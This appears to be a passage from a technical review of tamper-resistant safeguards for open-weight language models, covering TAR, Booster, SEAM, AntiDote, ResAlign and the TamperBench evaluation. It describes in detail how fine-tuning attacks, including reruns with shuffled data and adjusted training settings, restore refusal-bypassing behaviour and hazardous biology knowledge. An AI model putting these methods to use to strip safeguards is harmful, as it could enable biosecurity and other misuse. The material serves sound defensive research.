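TAR reduced general accuracy by 10.6 points on average, about a quarter of the model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The four other restrictions usually reduced it by one to three points. These MMLU figures leave out subjects related to the restricted one, so they don't show how much ordinary biology or chemistry a model lost. On a harder version of MMLU, Hossain and colleagues found an even larger difference before any attack, with a released TAR model scoring about 18% and the undefended model about 45%.

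### Refusals and the preference loss

The goal of a refusal safeguard is that, after the attack, the model still prefers refusing a harmful request to complying with it. The developer isn't trying to remove the model's knowledge of the subject. Maximum entropy would be a poor aim for this safeguard, because a completely undecided model would respond with random words instead of a clear refusal.

For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues therefore used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair here consists of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. In its standard form the loss is

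L_TR = −log σ(β[log(p(refusal)/p₀(refusal)) − log(p(harmful)/p₀(harmful))]),

where p is the probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the attack has multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls towards 0 as the model shifts towards the refusal and rises without limit as it shifts towards the harmful answer.

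The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers for 64 steps, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked model still favours refusals. After 100 rounds, the model favoured refusals almost every time, at every point in the simulated attacks.

The benefit was much smaller in the real tests, which consisted of five attacks with a different set of harmful conversations. After the attacks, the researchers gave the models prompts from HarmBench, a collection designed to get harmful answers out of models that normally refuse. The prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an improvement of 8.6 points. The gain may be small partly because the preference loss, as the paper notes, does not necessarily keep the attacker's own loss high. It rewards the model for preferring refusals in the developer's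 pairs of answers, and an attacker with other data may still make good progress.

The protected model was also easier to trick with prompts and less useful in general, even before anyone had tampered with it. HarmBench prompts succeeded against it 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score, graded out of 10 by another language model, fell from 8.1 to 6.3 despite some extra training on harmless conversations to improve it. By the conditions of Rosati and colleagues, this is a failure of stability. Tamirisa and colleagues say that robustness to prompts was not their priority, and they suggest starting from a stronger initial safeguard. One candidate is representation rerouting, which changes how a model internally represents harmful requests. But resistance to prompts is evidently a poor guide to resistance to tampering. In the same tests, the success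 rate against rerouting was 1.4% before fine-tuning and 84.8% afterwards, the worst result of all the defences they compared.

### What the protection depended on

Using the biosecurity model, Tamirisa and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They first left out one stage at a time.

| Training (accuracy in %) | MMLU before attacks | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks, average |
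|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Tamper-resistance training only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Nearly all of the resistance comes from the simulated attacks rather than the initial safeguard. Without the initial safeguard, however, the released model still answers 47.3% of the biology questions correctly, and fine-tuning it on dangerous material lowers that score. This makes sense because the first term of the objective depends on the model's behaviour only after an attacker has begun training. The initial safeguard covers the case where nobody trains the model.

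The weight of the tamper-resistance term, λ_TR, controls the trade-off between protection and general ability. The final biosecurity model used a value of 4. With a value of 1, the average WMDP score after attacks was 39.9% instead of 35.2%, and MMLU accuracy was 62.5% instead of 54.7%. The lower value therefore provided most of the protection and reduced general accuracy by less than five points, while the higher value added 4.7 points of protection and lowered general accuracy by another 7.8. It is hard to say more about the shape of the trade-off from only two settings, but a developer who cared about ordinary users might well choose the lower value. At that value, the finished model also had better general accuracy than it did after random mapping alone, presumably because the retain term in the second stage repaired some of the damage from the first.

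Longer inner loops gave more protection. The researchers trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each. With every increase, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall. A defender therefore has reason to simulate as many steps as their compute allows, although each training round needs more compute as the simulated attack gets longer. The researchers chose 64 steps as a compromise, and their results do not show at what length further increases would stop helping.

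They also tested what happens when the defender fails to anticipate a type of attack. One type, which combined harmless and harmful data, had defeated earlier versions of TAR. When they left it out of training, the two test attacks of this type raised the WMDP score to an average of 58.7%. When they included it, that average fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. These figures imply that the other 24 attacks also became less effective, by about eight points on average, so training against this type gave some protection against others.

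Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch specific weaknesses, and they expect future work to address the attacks that still succeed. But a patch only helps if the developer finds the weakness before releasing the weights, and the six attacks that raised the biosecurity score above 50% show that a careful search can still miss a lot. Patching will be enough only if the range of effective attacks is narrow enough for a developer to cover in advance, and an experiment with one added type of attack can't settle whether it is.

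### Fine-tuning the protected models for harmless purposes

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity and chemistry models on economics texts to test whether the protected models could still learn useful material. Both improved at economics without recovering much hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP. The biosecurity model's accuracy on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model improved in economics from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its WMDP score fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.5%.

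The test is easy to pass. Economics has little in common with cell biology or toxic chemicals, so a defence that interfered with learning only near the forget set would still pass. The researchers also did not fine-tune an unprotected model in the same way, so there is no baseline for the speed of learning. Since TAR had reduced general accuracy, some of the gain in economics may have been recovered accuracy rather than new learning.

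Users whose data overlaps with the forget set face a more serious problem. When TAR kept the WMDP score low after an attack, accuracy on the retain set was also low, because the attack had damaged the whole model and not just its knowledge of one dangerous subject. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable when the person fine-tuning the model is an attacker, since preserving its other abilities is then the attacker's job. But fine-tuning has the same effect whatever the user's intentions. They caution that harmless users must keep forget-set material out of their data or risk getting a poor model, and they acknowledge that this could make the method harder to use.

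How serious this is depends on what the forget set contains. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used general texts that a language model had labelled as cellular biology, along with artificially generated biology material. For cybersecurity, they used about 18,000 write-ups in which participants in hacking competitions explain how they solved the puzzles. Students and professionals routinely read this kind of material. A university adapting the biosecurity model into a cell biology tutor would probably have to fine-tune it on the subject that the defence had made destructive to learn. The economics test does not cover users who need the model to learn something close to the restricted subject.

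## What outside researchers found when they retested TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues published their code and the protected biosecurity model, so other researchers could repeat their tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), a group from Princeton and Google, did so within four months. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they found that attacks TAR had seemed to withstand could succeed if simply run again. The group had no obvious reason to want the approach to fail. Xiangyu Qi had led the 2023 study in which ten harmful examples undid a model's refusals, and Peter Henderson had co-written "Self-Destructing Models".

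### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues kept their retest close to the original. They used the TAR authors' code and, at those authors' request, the newer of two released models. They also kept to the TAR threat model, in which the attacker may only fine-tune the model. They chose three attacks from the TAR paper. According to the paper, two of these had failed completely, leaving the score on WMDP's biology questions near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples between runs.

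The TAR paper's original figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the paper had reported its results correctly. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs recovered more than 60%, compared with about 70% for the unprotected model.

An attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack works in 30% of runs. The chance that at least one of five runs works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and on average the attacker needs between three and four attempts. A defence that fails at random like this roughly triples the attacker's work, which is some protection, but far less than an average score close to guessing would suggest.

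Repetition was not even necessary. With ordinary changes to the training procedure, the attacks succeeded much more consistently and used no noticeable extra computation.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR paper averaged its results. The first version of the paper counted 28 attacks on the biosecurity model, of which 20 were variants of one approach applied to one dataset. Only two of the 28 were of the kind that worked best. Such an average depends on how many variants of each attack the researchers include, so adding ten more versions of an attack that fails would make the defence appear stronger even though the model had not changed.

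The problem also affects defences that don't use meta-learning. The group retested RepNoise, a defence by some of the researchers who had proposed the four conditions for immunization. Without simulating attacks, RepNoise trains a model to make its internal states on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, which should leave little information for an attacker to use. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

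But their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one in two of the three settings they tried. They also found that about 75% of the test questions appeared in RepNoise's training data. When they used their own fine-tuning code and separate questions for training and testing, they found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models.

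### An unstable start to training

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradient at each step. In the failed attacks, both rose sharply in the first few steps. A very large gradient changes the weights a lot in a single step. The group suspected that these early changes broke the model, and that the attacker spent the remaining steps training a damaged network.

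We can see how this happens in the model with one weight. Its harmful loss was ½(θ − 3)², and an attacker who started at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5 cut the loss from 2 to 0.5 in one step. Now suppose a defender makes the curve five times as steep, so that the loss is 2.5(θ − 3)². The gradient at θ = 1 is now −10 instead of −2, so the first step carries the weight past the solution to θ = 6, and the loss rises from 10 to 22.5. The second step overshoots in the other direction, to θ = −1.5, and the loss reaches about 51. The attack is failing, but the solution is still at θ = 3, the same distance from the starting point as before.

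In attacks where the early spike was largely absent, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the model regained most of its restricted knowledge every time. This is better evidence than a correlation between spikes and failed attacks, because Qi and colleagues removed the spike deliberately and the protection disappeared too. It isn't conclusive, since the changes that removed the spike may also have helped the attack in other ways. They concluded cautiously that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" instability at the start of fine-tuning.

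In a separate experiment, the group fine-tuned the protected model only on text from the retain set, which should contain nothing the defence was meant to remove. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions still recovered most of the way. A model can't learn facts from text that doesn't contain them, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, in a form the model couldn't use until further training. Fine-tuning a model protected with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples also largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions.

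In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) provide some independent support for the idea that TAR protects by breaking the model. They fine-tuned eleven open-weight models on harmful data for 500 steps and measured each one every 100 steps. Their safety score was the share of WMDP biology questions that a model got wrong, and their capability score was its average accuracy on three general tests. The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability across the attacks.

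The safety score is suspiciously good. The model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, whereas random guessing would get about 25%. Presumably the TAR model often failed to give a usable answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiplied the safety and capability scores at each point to measure overall tamper resistance, and TAR came last, behind models with no special defence. The ranking partly reflects their decision to give capability as much weight as safety. A developer who cared only about denying attackers a working model could regard the same result as a success.

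### What the meta-learned objective had found

Tamirisa and colleagues interpreted similar loss curves more favourably. In one of their long attacks, the model's entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps. They took this as clear evidence that the objective was working as intended, because TAR trains for maximum entropy during an attack.

The two interpretations are compatible. TAR's outer loop scores a starting point by how uncertain the model's predictions are after some simulated fine-tuning. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology would score well, but so would one that still has the knowledge and breaks when someone starts to train it, since a broken network can also spread its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and the second may be much easier for the outer loop to reach. Removing only the knowledge of cell biology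 would require separating it from other abilities that probably share many of the same weights, while making the model fragile would not.

If this is right, the meta-learning succeeded at the task its designers set. It found weights that made the simulated attacks, and others much like them, fail. But an attack can fail because of how the attacker trains, and that kind of failure is the most likely to disappear when someone trains a little differently. If the knowledge were absent, the model would have to relearn it under any training procedure.

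Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because reversing the attacker's loss disrupted only the first few steps of an attack. Judging by the retest, the protection still depended heavily on the first few steps, but the damage done there now lasted for hundreds more.

This explanation also accounts for a result in the TAR paper. When the defence held, the attacked model did poorly on the retain set as well as on dangerous biology. Removing only the dangerous knowledge should not have hurt the model's performance on the retain set.

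### Damage to ordinary uses

TAR's developers had checked the model's general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues gave the same model a wider set of tests before any attack. The first four rows of the table show accuracy, and the last two show how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Test (%) | Unprotected model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
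| GSM8K, grade-school maths problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The model had almost completely lost the ability to do grade-school maths. When it was asked how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs, its answer began plausibly but within a few words turned into fragments of unrelated words and computer code.

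The TAR paper's two main measures, MMLU and WMDP, could both miss a model's inability to write coherently. Researchers score MMLU by checking which of four letters the model gives the highest probability as the next word, so the model never has to write anything. They usually score WMDP in a similar way. A maths problem, by contrast, requires several correct sentences in a row, and a model that makes a mistake at any point will usually get the answer wrong.

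TAR's model was also very sensitive to a minor detail of how the prompt began. The group tried two versions, and the table shows the more favourable result for each test. With the less favourable version, the model scored 0.1% on the maths problems and 0% on the programming tasks. The detail made little difference to the unprotected model on these tests.

Harmless biology suffered too. The group had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They then measured the fluency of the models' answers by their perplexity. To compute it, they had an older language model, GPT-2, assign a probability p to each successive word of an answer. With the average taken over all the words,

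perplexity = exp(average of −log p).

A perplexity of 4 means that each word was about as hard for GPT-2 to predict as a choice between four equally likely words. The unprotected model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, and the TAR model's had 16.4. This prompt format was again the most favorable to TAR of those tested. In three others, TAR's perplexity was between 45 and 92, while the unprotected model's never exceeded about 6. When asked to define enzymes, the TAR model produced fragments of text in several languages followed by a repeated numeral.

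This is direct evidence for a worry that the economics test in the TAR paper could not address. The model could not reliably explain what microbiology is, so someone who wanted a cell biology tutor would have trouble with it even before trying to fine-tune it.

The last two rows of the table show that restricting one kind of knowledge weakened a different safeguard. The TAR model complied with harmful requests outside biology more often than the original did. On HEx-PHI, the 330 instructions Qi used in the 2023 study, the rate of harmful answers more than quadrupled. The group suggests that training in the new restriction partly undid the model's refusal training, much as fine-tuning on harmless data does in other models. Developers who want both kinds of safeguard in one model would have to prevent this.

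### The TAR authors' corrections

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They thanked members of the group in their revised paper, investigated the discrepancies and found two faults in their own work.

The first problem was that the retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so TAR had been preserving some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. The first model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored near the level of random guessing on WMDP biology under the standard method. Qi and colleagues found that it scored above 45% when they put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a new model, which no longer had this weakness.

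The first model was less safe on dangerous subjects than it looked, but correcting this made the new model worse at harmless biology. The first model's answers to the 100 basic questions had a perplexity of 5.0, not far from the unprotected model's 3.8, and cleaning the data raised this to 16.4. The first model had been more reliable on ordinary biology than it should have been, perhaps because of the biology text that had leaked into the retain set.

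The second fault was in the order of the training data. A software library had replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. This made the attacks partly familiar to TAR, although the tests were supposed to show how it coped with unfamiliar ones. The fault may have mattered a great deal because TAR depended so much on the first few steps, and a test attack could begin with the same batches of text that TAR had trained against.

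With this fixed, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times and confirmed that the results varied. The attacker's loss stayed high in every run for about 500 steps, then the runs diverged. They withdrew the claim that TAR could resist thousands of steps, which had been based on attacks of up to 5,000, and now claim only that it resists hundreds. They also repeated every attack three times and reported the averages. For biosecurity, the average WMDP score after attacks rose slightly, from 31.3% in the first version of the paper to 35.2% in the revised one.

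The retest does not refute the narrower claim, because the repeated attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues found consistent protection only up to 500. The narrower claim is also closer to what the critics had asked for. They cited the certification of burglary-resistant safes, which is useful because each rating specifies the tools and the time. One rating, for example, means that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

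TAR's revised claim is clearer about the length of attack it covers than about the methods. It holds for nearly all of the attacks in the paper, but one still restored the biosecurity score to 68%. Averaging three runs of each attack also hides the kind of variation the retest exposed. If two runs leave the score at 25% and the third raises it to 61%, the average is 37%, which looks like a fairly successful defence even though the attacker now has a dangerous model. Hossain and colleagues later cited the retest as a case in which unreliable testing had led to contested and overturned conclusions.

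*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT master's thesis (Zhang, 2025), also found that TAR's protection varied between runs. TAR made a model harder to tamper with than one with no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations (the random conditions at the start of a run) and failed from others. Zhang considers this a critical risk because a single failure of the defence is enough for misuse. An attacker who succeeds once can also share the resulting weights, so others can use them without repeating the attack.

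## Later defences and a common test of them

TAR took a lot of compute to train and damaged the models it protected. Researchers soon proposed alternatives meant to avoid one or both problems. Four of these differ in how much of meta-learning they keep. ResAlign, a defence for image generators, keeps the whole procedure, with many steps of simulated fine-tuning inside each update. Booster simulates a single step. AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that plays the attacker, and SEAM doesn't simulate an attack. Each paper reports better results than earlier methods, but the papers test against different attacks and measure harm in different ways. TamperBench, a common test, shows how some of these defences compare when the attacker is free to search for the best method.

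### Booster: making a harmful step achieve less

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, began by watching a model lose its refusals. When they fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B on harmful answers, its loss on such answers fell quickly, even for answers it had not trained on. Fine-tuning on a harmless task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, slightly raised that loss. They concluded that a defence should reduce how much each harmful step achieves. Booster does this by minimising

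L_refuse(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α∇L_harm(θ)/‖∇L_harm(θ)‖)].

L_refuse is the ordinary loss on harmful questions paired with refusals. The term in square brackets is the drop in harmful loss that one simulated step would produce. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every simulated step the same length, α.

TAR trains a model so that an attack ends with a bad result for the attacker, whereas Booster trains it so that a simulated attack step changes the harmful loss only slightly. Huang and colleagues had first tried to maximise the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the model collapsed and answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Mitchell and colleagues had run into similar instability.

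Booster's objective has an odd consequence in the model with one weight. The harmful loss is ½(θ − 3)², so a step of length 0.5 from θ = 1 to θ = 1.5 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.125, a drop of 0.875. The same step from θ = 2 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125, a drop of 0.375. The extra term therefore favours the start closer to the harmful solution, because less remains to be learned there. Only the refusal term keeps the model from giving harmful answers.

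In a model with billions of weights, Booster can also reduce the drop in harmful loss by moving the model to a place where that loss is nearly flat, because the drop from a short step is about α times the length of the gradient. The measurements fit both explanations. The Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary model, but its loss then fell slowly and was well above the ordinary model's after 2,000 steps.

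Booster has the form of MAML with one inner step and uses the same first-order shortcut, but it takes only the look-ahead from MAML. A single step shows the slope of the loss around the released weights but little about where a long attack would end. The advantage is that it keeps compute low. Each update needs three gradients, and the safety training took 1.9 hours, compared with 0.5 hours for ordinary safety training.

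Huang and colleagues considered the case where a customer uploads data and the company that owns the model runs the fine-tuning. The attacker can add harmful examples to the data but cannot choose how the training works. In the main test, a tenth of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful. After fine-tuning, a classifier judged 8.3% of the Booster model's answers to harmful questions unsafe, compared with 33.7% for an ordinary model and 32.1% for one protected with RepNoise. All three models reached about 93% accuracy on the customer's harmless task.

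Booster slows the loss of refusals, but its protection weakened as the attack grew, and a large enough dataset still removes most of the benefit. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, the share of unsafe answers rose to 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% without it. With 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, and a tenth of them harmful, the figures were 50.9% and 75.3%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of defences that act before fine-tuning.

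### SEAM: making harmful training ruin the model

SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), is designed to make harmful training destroy the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with nothing worth using. The 2024 retest suggested that TAR also protected its model partly by breaking it, but SEAM does this on purpose. The paper took its title from the earlier work on self-destructing models by Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted to make a harmful task as hard to learn as it would be from random weights.

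Their method compares two gradients at the model's current weights. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary, benign ones. SEAM makes the cosine of the angle between them as low as possible. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After one harmful training step of size η, the loss on benign answers is approximately

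L_b(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_h·g_b.

Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. If they point in the same direction, the harmful step also lowers the benign loss by 0.2. If they point in opposite directions, it raises the benign loss by 0.2, so an attacker who makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at benign ones. With opposed gradients, a step of harmless training also raises the harmful loss, so in principle ordinary users can fine-tune the model without weakening its safeguard.

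The full objective adds two terms:

L_unlearn(θ) + a·L_refuse(θ) + b·cos(g_h, g_b),

where a and b are weights. L_unlearn pushes the harmful loss up, with a logarithm to keep it from growing too fast. The attacker then has further to go and does more damage on the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the protected model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term instead, harmful fine-tuning no longer damaged the model's abilities, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

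Differentiating the cosine requires second derivatives, because the gradients in it are already first derivatives. Wang and colleagues shift the weights very slightly, recompute the gradients and estimate the second derivatives from the difference, rather than computing them directly. SEAM has no inner loop and is not meta-learning, although the cosine roughly predicts what a single harmful step would do.

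In one experiment, the researchers built the defence with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with seven others. They used five attacks of increasing intensity on Llama-2-7B, and the table gives results for three. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Llama-2-7B (%) | Ordinary model, harmfulness | Ordinary model, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
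|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest attack | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Middle attack | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest attack | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The stronger attacks wrecked the model, as the defence was designed to ensure. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main tests met this standard. However, the weakest attack in the table narrowly meets it. That result also points to a limit on the deterrent, since an attacker who ruins one copy of an open-weight model still has the original file and can start again.

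SEAM did better than TAR on trainability. After fine-tuning on four harmless tasks, the protected model scored at most 1.5 points below an unprotected one, and it scored higher on two of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, where the safeguard might be expected to interfere. The SEAM model kept its general ability and still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the unprotected one. These tests compare final scores and don't show whether the protected model learned as quickly.

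The objective does not require the gradients to stay opposed once the weights have moved some distance. The researchers tested a few attacks adapted to the defence, but left a fuller study of attackers who try to preserve the model's abilities to future work. They also did not test very large models.

### AntiDote: a second network as the attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) trained the attacker alongside the language model. The attacker is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes as input the model's internal states as the model processes a harmful prompt, then produces a small change δ to the model's weights.

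The two networks train in turn. While the language model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to produce changes that make the model prefer harmful answers. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed, and the language model learns to prefer refusals even with the harmful change applied. Both phases use the loss

−log σ(log p(refusal) − log p(harmful)),

where p is the probability that the altered model, with weights θ + δ, gives to an answer. The hypernetwork tries to raise this loss and the language model tries to lower it. TAR's preference loss for refusals is similar, but it measures each probability relative to the original model's.

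The language model also trains on ordinary tasks, with the harmful change removed. Sanyal and colleagues think this helps preserve its abilities, because the training signal for usefulness comes from an undamaged model.

One run of the hypernetwork replaces a whole simulated attack, which saves a lot of computation. The training has two levels, as in meta-learning, but the inner level trains the attacker rather than a copy of the language model. AntiDote is therefore better described as adversarial training against changes to the weights. Whether it protects against real fine-tuning depends on how closely the hypernetwork's changes resemble the result of hundreds of training steps.

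Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with between 0.6 and 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on one part harmful data to four parts harmless data, then measured the share of unsafe answers. These are the results for four of the models.

| Unsafe answers after fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary safety training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
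| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.8 | 30.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

AntiDote had the lowest share for nine of the ten models, but Booster had already achieved most of the reduction and was slightly ahead on Aya Expanse. In a separate comparison on four harmless tasks, AntiDote averaged 6.3% and Booster 7.3%, though Booster did better on the mathematics task, with 6.5% against 8.8%. Sanyal and colleagues also ran 52 attacks, including both prompt tricks and changes to weights, and AntiDote did best on most of them.

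In the fine-tuning tests, four-fifths of the data was harmless. That is a reasonable model of a customer trying to hide harmful examples from a company, but someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need to hide anything.

### ResAlign: simulating many kinds of fine-tuning

People who use image generators often fine-tune them to draw a particular face or imitate a style. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that this can bring back sexual images that a developer had trained a model not to produce, even if all the new pictures are harmless. Their defence, ResAlign, minimises

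L_unsafe(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_unsafe(θ_FT) − L_unsafe(θ)].

L_unsafe is low when the model is bad at producing unsafe images, and R penalises changes in how it handles harmless prompts. θ_FT is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much of its unsafe ability the model regains. L_unsafe is the ordinary loss on unsafe images with the sign reversed, so the bracket is the same quantity that Booster penalises, except that ResAlign measures it after up to 30 training steps instead of one.

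Working out how the starting weights affect θ_FT is again the expensive part. Li, Gu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a compromise between doing well on the new data and staying close to the start:

θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2γ),

where L_FT is the loss on the new data and γ sets how far the weights may move. At the minimum the two terms balance, and differentiating this condition gives the outer gradient

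(I + γH)⁻¹ ∇L_unsafe(θ_FT),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT at the endpoint. The program needs only the endpoint of the simulated training and does not have to store the path that led there. It also never has to build the matrix H, because a few repeated calculations approximate the answer.

We can check this with the one-weight model. If the new task has its best value at θ = 3, the start is θ = 1 and γ is 1, the compromise is θ = 2, which is also where a single training step of size 0.5 ended earlier. The factor in front of the gradient is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as the exact factor for that step, whereas the first-order shortcut would use 1.

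ResAlign is meta-learning in the full sense. For each simulation, it draws a new batch of data, a training method and settings for that method. It averages the outer gradients from several simulations before updating the starting weights. ResAlign trains on many kinds of fine-tuning, much as MAML trains on many tasks, so that the safeguard will survive new kinds.

Li, Gu and colleagues measured the effect of this variety. They fine-tuned versions of the model on harmless pictures, then counted how often prompts from a test set led to sexual images. Without the look-ahead, the rate was 22.7%. A look-ahead that simulated fine-tuning with fixed data and settings reduced it only to 18.3%. Varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from varying the simulated fine-tuning rather than from the look-ahead itself. TAR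 had also benefited from more varied simulated attacks.

In the main comparison, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced sexual images for 36.0% of the test prompts. ResAlign reduced this to 0.1%. After fine-tuning on two harmless image datasets, the rate rose to 1.9% with one and 6.9% with the other, compared with 10.4% and 22.1% for the best earlier methods. This fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, several times longer than any simulated run. Image quality stayed close to the original model's.

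When the researchers mixed a larger share of unsafe images into the fine-tuning data, the rate rose, but it stayed below that of the other methods. They consider perfect resistance to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible. An adversary can treat the forbidden images as another task to learn, and pretrained generators are good at learning new tasks from a few examples.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

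Booster, SEAM and AntiDote were each tested against their own set of attacks, with different measures of success. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, to apply the same procedure to every model. They tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected and released, including the TAR model.

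Eight of the nine kinds of tampering were forms of fine-tuning. Two of these used only harmless data, to represent users who damage a safeguard by accident, and six used harmful data in various forms. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings, for about 6,700 runs in all. The ninth kind altered the model's internal states but not its weights. A search would have taken too much computation, so its settings came from earlier work.

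From each set of 40 runs, the researchers discarded those that lowered the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question. They then kept the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score. This imitates an attacker who makes many attempts and wants a model that still works.

The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights. Four of the five protected models were little or no better than undefended models at resisting deliberate tampering. One of them, which uses contrastive representation learning (CRL), held up somewhat better after fine-tuning on harmless data, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

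TAR was the partial exception, cutting the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. After malicious tampering, it also refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The benefit was larger under a second automatic grader, with average scores after malicious tampering of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

TAR lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score even before any tampering, to about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model failed to answer with the requested letter in 22% of cases. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model mark the answers more leniently, the score rose only to 0.24.

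TamperBench measured refusals but not knowledge restrictions, where TAR's own results had been much stronger. It also did not cover SEAM or AntiDote.

### Retraining the defences

A released model might perform badly because its developers made poor choices, even if the method is sound. Hossain and colleagues therefore applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-trained version and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used the settings recommended in the original papers and repeated the full set of attacks.

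None of the seven defences withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. For Booster, CRL and two others, the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, about what guessing would give. Even so, the models' average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

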